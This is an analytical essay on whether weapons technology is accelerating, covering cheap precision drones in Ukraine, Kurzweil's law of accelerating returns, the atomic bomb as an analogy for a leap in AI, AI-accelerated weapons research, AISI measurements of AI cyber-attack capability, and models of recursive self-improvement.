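Horowitz calls the new situation "precise mass", meaning that armies can use accurate weapons in very large numbers because each one is cheap. He set out the idea in *Foreign Affairs* at the end of 2024. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he attributes the change to artificial intelligence and autonomy, the spread of precision guidance, and commercial manufacturing. He says precision guidance is about fifty years old, but almost any country and some armed groups can now afford it.

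Later events support him on this point. Iran strained the air defences of much richer countries in 2026, and the United States copied Iran's drone. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) goes further and argues that several trends in Ukraine together amount to a "revolution in military affairs", a structural change in how wars work. Horowitz and Kahn expect precise mass to become a regular feature of war, like the machine gun or the tank. Their prediction does not depend on drones continuing to improve.

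Biddle thinks the changes are incremental, as they have been for a century. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military Strategy in the Contemporary World* (2023), he argues that results depend less on equipment than on how well armies use cover, concealment, depth and reserves. Russia lost between half and 96% of its pre-war tanks in the first year, depending on the estimate. Counting replacements, Germany lost 113% of the number it started the year with in 1943 and 122% in 1944, and few people then concluded that the tank was obsolete. He adds that videos make FPV drones look more effective than they are because nobody posts the misses.

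He also estimates that artillery caused about two casualties per 100 rounds in the First World War, three in the Second and eight in Ukraine, and calls the rise almost linear, at 0.05 a year. A slow exponential fits these three figures just as well. A fourfold rise from about 1916 to 2022 is growth of 1.3% a year, or a doubling in 53 years. Neither fit shows a sudden acceleration when drones began to find targets for the guns.

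Biddle wrote before FPV drones became dominant, so his figures for the main cause of casualties are out of date. His tank comparison has also become harder to interpret, because a low loss rate may mean crews keep their tanks away from the front. But Jajcay's success rates support Biddle's warning about the videos, and the flat total of Russian losses fits Biddle's view that armies adapt.

The evidence on how well dispersion works against drones is mixed. Russian assault groups shrank to four to six soldiers in 2025, yet Ukraine still reported about 1,200 Russian losses a day in December. The Small Wars Journal article treats this as a failure of dispersion. But the daily figure is only slightly above the 2025 average, and Russia took 31 to 34% more territory in 2025 than in 2024, so the smaller groups may have prevented heavier losses. The momentum shifted in 2026, which the Council on Foreign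 Relations attributes largely to Ukraine's improved ability to strike command posts, radars and supply routes behind the front. That is a larger effect than Biddle's argument would predict from cheap drones.

"Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War" (Calcara, Gilli et al., 2022) made the most systematic case against a drone revolution, just before FPV drones appeared. It tested the claims that drones favour the attacker, help weak states against strong ones, and do away with close combat. Its theory describes air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. Since the 1960s, radar and missiles have made the sky so deadly that anything in it must avoid detection or be shot down. Drones face the same contest, and they need trained crews, electronic warfare and other expensive support.

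They examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and found no support for any of the three claims. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to great effect, but it was the stronger side and had Turkish help. The decisive battle, for the city of Shusha, took place in fog. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces climbed to the city on foot and fought at close range, with no help from armed drones. Armenia, the weaker side, had few drones and turned to ballistic missiles as a last resort.

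The study covers only large drones of the TB2's class, which weigh more than 600 kilograms, and Calcara and colleagues say their conclusions concern the current generation. For that class, their conclusions have largely held in the war in Ukraine. In the summer of 2022, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues warned again in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* that large drones were vulnerable to air defences, and the TB2 soon lost most of its role at the front.

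The theory only partly applies to small drones because they are cheap enough to lose. A $500 drone doesn't need to survive radar-guided missiles, which are too expensive to fire at it. The contest between hiding and finding has instead moved to radio frequencies and cables, and jamming still stopped almost a third of Jajcay's flights.

Soldiers still fight at close range, and the stalemates of 2024 and 2025 are little evidence that drones favour the attacker. The claim that drones help weaker states has gained the most support. Ukraine has used drones to offset shortages of shells and soldiers, and Iran has used them to wear down opponents that have far better air forces. But Ukraine still needs foreign money and Chinese parts for its drones, and Russia can buy many of the same parts.

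## What weapons history can show about a technological singularity

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil believes that whenever one technology has little room left to improve, another takes over, and he expects this pattern to lead to a singularity. A $500 drone that does some of the work of a $200,000 missile fits the pattern. Other writers treat the atomic bomb as a precedent for a sudden leap in artificial intelligence, or expect AI to speed up weapons research.

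### When one curve ends, does another take over?

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes technology as an evolutionary process with two kinds of feedback. Engineers use the best tools of one stage to build the next, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more money into it, which raises the growth rate again. Any particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, produces exponential growth only until its potential is exhausted. Engineers then switch to a different method, and growth continues. The law therefore allows individual technologies to follow S-curves, as long as each new curve starts about when the last flattens.

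His best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers, and the line curved upward even on a logarithmic scale. Across five successive technologies, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 (26% growth a year), every two years until 1966 (41%), and every year by 2001 (100%). He concluded that the overall pace of technical progress doubles about every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. Growth stays finite in his account, and by "Singularity" he means change so fast that it looks like a rupture to people with unaided brains.

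If the law held for weapons, performance on a given measure would keep rising across several technologies, and the combined growth rate would at least hold steady. In Kurzweil's stronger version, the growth rate itself would increase both before and after 1945.

Up to 1945, the record looks much as he would expect. Dupuy's score for a typical army grew at a rising rate as shells, tanks and aircraft overtook older weapons. The jet engine fits even better. It arrived as propeller aircraft were approaching their speed limit, and the airspeed record then grew slightly faster than before. Far fewer such successors have appeared since then.

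| Measure | Technology that took over | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive yield | Fission (1945), then fusion (1952) | No new record since 1961 |
| Speed of crewed jets | Jet engine (1940s) | No new record since 1976 |
| Range | Long-range rocket (1944) | Near its limit, the far side of the Earth, by 1960 |
| Bomb accuracy | Laser guidance (1968) | Misses now smaller than most targets |
| Price of a guided shot | FPV drone (2023) | Little sign of a further fall |

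Kurzweil also claims that the time between major shifts halves every decade. Fusion followed fission after seven years. If the interval between new sources of explosive energy had then halved every decade, weapon designers would have found more than 300 others by now, but they have found none. The comparison is a little unfair, since Kurzweil describes technology as a whole.

It is reasonable to say that weapons progress moved from yield to accuracy and then to lower cost, because engineers do turn to whatever still brings useful gains. But defending the law this way makes it almost impossible to test, since someone who can change the measure whenever growth stops will always find something that is growing.

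The feedback Kurzweil describes in computing helps explain why weapons developed differently. Faster computers help engineers design the next ones, and cheaper computing attracts new buyers. Building a bigger bomb doesn't make the next one easier to design, and governments that could already destroy every large enemy city had little use for more explosive power. The total yield of the American stockpile has fallen by about 96% since 1960. Even in computing, the stronger version of Kurzweil's law, in which the rate of exponential growth itself rises, is doubtful. By Smil's figures, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, so the growth was exponential but its rate didn't rise. Transistor count is only one factor in computing speed per dollar, so this doesn't refute Kurzweil's chart, but it is the factor most people have in mind when they cite computers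 as proof that technology accelerates.

### The bomb as a precedent for a leap in AI

AI Impacts estimates that the first atomic bombs equalled about 7,000 years of progress in explosives at the earlier rate. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warns against inferring from this that AI might make a similar leap, because the inference confuses the history of explosives with the behaviour of a single pile of uranium.

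Each fission in a nuclear pile releases neutrons that can cause further fissions. The reaction dies out if each fission causes 0.99 others on average, but at 1.01 it grows exponentially, far faster than people can add uranium. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has used this as an analogy for how AI might improve slowly while people add to its abilities, then faster and faster once it is good enough to improve itself.

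Grace thinks the analogy may be important but is unrelated to the leap in explosive power between 1940 and 1945. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions, though chemical ones. The leap came from switching to a natural energy source on a completely different scale, with no sources in between. She sees no obvious counterpart in AI.

Critical mass helps explain why nobody built a weak atomic bomb first, but Grace calculates that it accounts for very little of the leap. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if bombs had grown stronger gradually over those years, explosives would have made about a thousand years of progress every year.

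In a companion article, Grace lists reasons to expect an abrupt leap in AI that don't depend on the bomb. A single insight can greatly improve software, and developers can use a new algorithm without building a factory. The basic ingredients of intelligence may be simple, and AI may speed up its own development. She also began collecting sudden advances in other fields. The most interesting after nuclear weapons was the 1986 discovery of materials that conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than before, an advance equal to about 150 years of earlier progress. She describes such leaps as historical exceptions. The bomb therefore shows that an enormous leap is possible, but it is weak evidence that one will happen in AI.

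Some critics reject this use of history entirely. The atomic bomb was not a leap in cost per ton of explosive power, but they suspect that people choose such measures, and convenient time windows, to hide the leap. They argue that what mattered in 1945 was a fact of physics. A kilogram of uranium holds about 17 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, which physicists could calculate from the masses of atoms but not from any trend in explosives.

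The accusation doesn't fit Grace's article on AI, which measures explosives by their strength relative to TNT and calls the bomb a staggeringly abrupt development. The point about physics is stronger, because both the size of the leap and the maximum energy per kilogram could be calculated from atomic masses but not from the earlier trend. But atomic masses did not show when the leap would come, or whether it would. Most physicists thought an atomic bomb was impossible until shortly before they learned how to make one. The objection also counts against citing the bomb as a forecast for AI. Intelligence has no equivalent of the table of atomic masses, so nobody can calculate how large a leap would be or where it would end.

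Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, also warns against using the bomb as a guide to other technologies. His history shows how much the project's speed depended on money. The United States spent about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. At its peak, the project employed one in every thousand Americans. All five major powers in the war attempted a bomb, but only the United States, with British help, finished one before the war ended.

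### What the charts leave out

Anyone who charts the progress of weapons has to choose a measure and an end date, and either choice can decide the result. The atomic bomb was a 4,300-fold increase in energy per kilogram, but a 16-fold increase on one reading of Dupuy's index. Record yields doubled every 1.4 years on average if the series ends in 1961, and every seven years if it ends in 2026, although the record has not risen since 1961. Kott's fitted exponents also depend on the choice of weights, which a computer picked to give the most regular curve.

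The data are also sparse. The main yield series has only four explosions, and the submarine accuracy series has only four missiles. Growth rates based on so few points are rough, but a long flat stretch is much more certain. No plausible error in the early figures could explain why the record yield has not risen since 1961.

Secrecy can make a series seem to slow down near its end, because governments hide their newest weapons. A chart of explosives based on public sources in July 1945 would have been nearly flat. The F-117 stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, but the US Air Force did not admit it existed until 1988. Missile accuracy and stealth may therefore have improved more since 1990 than published estimates suggest. Secrecy can't explain the end of the yield series, because instruments around the world would detect a 100-megaton explosion.

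None of these series includes biological or cyber weapons. A disease has no explosive yield, and Dupuy's formula counts the men within reach of each strike, so it cannot score an infection that spreads from person to person. States that have signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons also have good reason to hide a programme, as the Soviet Union did. The effect of a cyber weapon depends on the victim's software, so the same program may be devastating one month and useless the next. Either kind of weapon could have improved rapidly since 1945 without changing the charts. The slowdown in bombs and aircraft is well established, but it does not prove that humanity's total capacity for destruction has stopped growing.

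### Steady growth can hide harder research

A curve of performance also leaves out how much work went into each improvement. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, separate the two with a simple equation:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Research productivity is the percentage growth per researcher. The density of computer chips kept doubling at a steady pace, but by the time of the study this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Productivity therefore fell by a factor of more than 18 over about four decades, halving roughly every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in a range of industries, products and firms.

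A rising straight line on a logarithmic chart can mean that progress is as easy as ever, or that it is getting much harder while budgets grow to compensate. A flat line does not necessarily mean that weapons have become harder to improve. Record bomb yields stopped rising after 1961 partly because governments stopped paying for bigger bombs.

Fighter aircraft look more like chips, because their performance scores grew more slowly with each generation up to the fourth while the price of each aircraft kept climbing. But price is a poor measure of research effort. Repeating the calculation for fighters would require the number of engineers who worked on each generation, which the published series don't include.

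Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier draft of the study, asks why percentage growth per researcher should be the benchmark. Doubling 2,000 transistors adds 2,000, while doubling 2 billion adds 2 billion. Measured by transistors added, each researcher now achieves far more than in 1971. But percentage growth is the right measure for a singularity, because the percentage growth rate itself has to rise. If research productivity keeps falling, even constant percentage growth requires more and more researchers. Their number can't keep growing 18-fold every few decades if they are all human, but it might if machines can do the research.

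### A century of weapons in ten years

The record of bombs and missiles refutes the claim that all technology accelerates. It is weak evidence about whether AI will accelerate, because weapons lack the feedback loop in Good's argument, in which intelligent machines design better ones. AI could still restart the growth of weapons if it took over weapons research.

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists producing a century of military advances in less than a decade. Armies would go from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, and soon after to nuclear missiles and stealth. He illustrates the value of a technological lead with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimates the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead. By his figures, the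 coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. If research ran ten times as fast, a lead of two or three years would give the same advantage.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and AI models become about ten times as efficient at using it. Together these would allow the number of AI researchers of a given ability to grow 25-fold a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total effort would grow faster than it ever has. Their forecast of a century of progress in a decade doesn't require AI to improve its own software, or developers to keep adding computing power.

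In one thought experiment, the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Manhattan Project takes three months from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima.

If research consisted only of thinking, this pace would be easy to reach. A century's progress would take a roughly fixed number of researcher-years, so ten times as many researchers could finish it in a tenth of the time if they didn't duplicate each other's work. But weapons also need testing and production. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be less explosive where experiments are slow or expensive. Aschenbrenner concedes there may be "many frictions", but he thinks a billion superintelligent scientists could still do a lot.

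A simple formula shows how much these frictions could matter. If thinking takes up a share s of a project's time, and AI makes the thinking n times as fast, then:

new time = old time × (s/n + 1 − s)

Major American weapons programmes take about 11 years to deliver a first usable capability. If half of that time were spent thinking and AI made the thinking instantaneous, the other half would still take five and a half years, so the programme would be only twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to eliminate at least 90% of the time. The 50% is only an illustration, because GAO's figures don't separate thinking from testing and building.

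The Manhattan Project offers evidence for both sides. According to Ord, separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium took about 60% of the budget. The main method was gaseous diffusion, and 89% of its cost went into building the plant. Ten times as many physicists could not have built the plant ten times as fast. But the Americans had also tried centrifuges and abandoned them. After the war, small teams got centrifuges working with fairly minor innovations and existing engineering techniques, and the centrifuges turned out to be about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams committed too early to one basic design. Better thinking might therefore have made much of the plant unnecessary.

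Testing is harder to avoid. A simulation of a hypersonic glider is only as good as the flight data engineers use to check it, and a sensor for finding submarines has to be tested in a real ocean. Cheap weapons made from commercial parts face fewer delays. The American copy of the Shahed went through the Pentagon's buying process in 18 months. AI would therefore probably speed up the development of drones, guidance software and cyber attacks well before that of submarines or bombers.

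The Gulf War is a weaker example than it looks, because the coalition had spent years building its weapons and training with them. Laser-guided bombs were already 23 years old. Biddle argued in the 1990s that the lopsided result also depended on Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions. A two-year lead in the laboratory gives no advantage in battle until a country has manufactured the weapons and its troops have learned to use them. That took about 20 years in the cases HERO studied. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories and robot armies to remove this delay. They might, but that would require rapid progress in robotics as well as in research.

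He also predicts that research by AI could bring weapons with "thousandfold increases in destructive power", but physics limits how much energy a warhead can release per kilogram. The best nuclear warheads yield about 6 kilotons per kilogram, and perfect fusion of their usual fuel would yield 50, about eight times as much. Converting matter entirely into energy would yield about 21,500 kilotons per kilogram, or 3,600 times the best warhead, but that would require antimatter, and physicists have made far less than a millionth of a gram of it. A thousandfold increase is more likely to come from building more or bigger weapons, or from biological weapons, which have no comparable limit.

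### How fast AI is improving at cyber attacks

Cyber attack is the military use of AI with the clearest record of rapid growth. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on tasks such as taking apart an unfamiliar program or breaking into a web application. It measures the length of a task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. From each model's successes and failures, it estimates the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

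AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase each year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded the trend. By comparison, record bomb yields doubled every ten months between Nagasaki and the first multi-megaton hydrogen bomb.

AISI's earlier estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every eight months. AISI treats the change as an acceleration, but the two estimates are only three months apart, so part of the change is probably a revision caused by a few new data points. The newer figure is fairly robust, since leaving out any one model before Mythos Preview still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from results on software tasks by METR, an American research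 organization.

The trend after February 2026 is less clear because the test had become too easy for the newest models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With this limit, the results understate what the models can do, but without it the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length. If a model's success rate stayed above 80% however long the task, the calculated length would be infinite even though the model's abilities were finite. A sudden vertical climb in this series could therefore result from the measure alone.

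Task length also doesn't measure damage. No rule converts hours of expert work into disabled computers the way the cube-root rule converts a bomb's yield into an area of destruction. In a more realistic test, AISI had models attack simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a different attack in three of ten. However, nobody was defending these networks, and the models started with access to them. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. Damage may therefore grow much more slowly than task length, just as Russian losses stayed flat in 2025 while Ukrainian drone production more than doubled.

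### Can AI keep its own acceleration going?

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions under which one would follow.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much faster researchers would find improvements if the technology were already 1% better, with the same number of people and computers. If they would find them less than 1% faster, growth slows unless somebody keeps adding researchers. At exactly 1%, growth is exponential. Above 1%, the growth rate rises by itself, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. The uranium pile has a similar threshold, but just above it the chain reaction grows exponentially, while AI would grow superexponentially.

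In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the figure is well below 1%, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite Bloom's study. Weapons probably belong in the same group. AI has an additional feedback loop, because better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. With this loop included, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes:

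return to research × effect of AI's ability on research × effect of algorithms on AI's ability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency triples when developers can reach the same ability with a third of the computing. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so the return is about 1.

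The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI ability by combining results from many tests. One point on the index corresponds to about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. For the acceleration to continue, each extra point must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive.

The actual effect seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a more recent survey, engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of ln 4 / 16, or about 9%, per point. Meeting the threshold would have required making them almost 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

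The 15% threshold is uncertain too, because estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. The table shows the threshold recalculated for several of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list, still assuming research effort triples every year.

| Algorithmic efficiency grows each year by | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (Cunningham and colleagues' choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
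| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold lately, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues may therefore be right that the feedback is not yet strong enough, but this is far from certain. They also think it is getting stronger and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

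Even if AI passes the threshold, it may not stay above it. Suppose training an AI model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's computing to zero would halve the total, and progress would then stall. Missile designers faced a similar problem, since correcting errors in speed and vertical angle did not reduce the compass error. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", which would look superexponential for a while but end as an S-curve.

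The acceleration could also remain narrow. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics, and much more slowly at everything else. Software for cyber attacks would then benefit early. Missiles, ships and aircraft would benefit less, because engineers have to physically build and test them.

Politics could slow AI before it reaches any technical limit, as the 1963 test ban helped to do for bombs. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues quote from *The Economist*. But the test ban was relatively easy to accept because the armed forces had little use for a 100-megaton bomb. Companies and governments have many uses for more capable AI, so a comparable limit would have to overcome much stronger demand.
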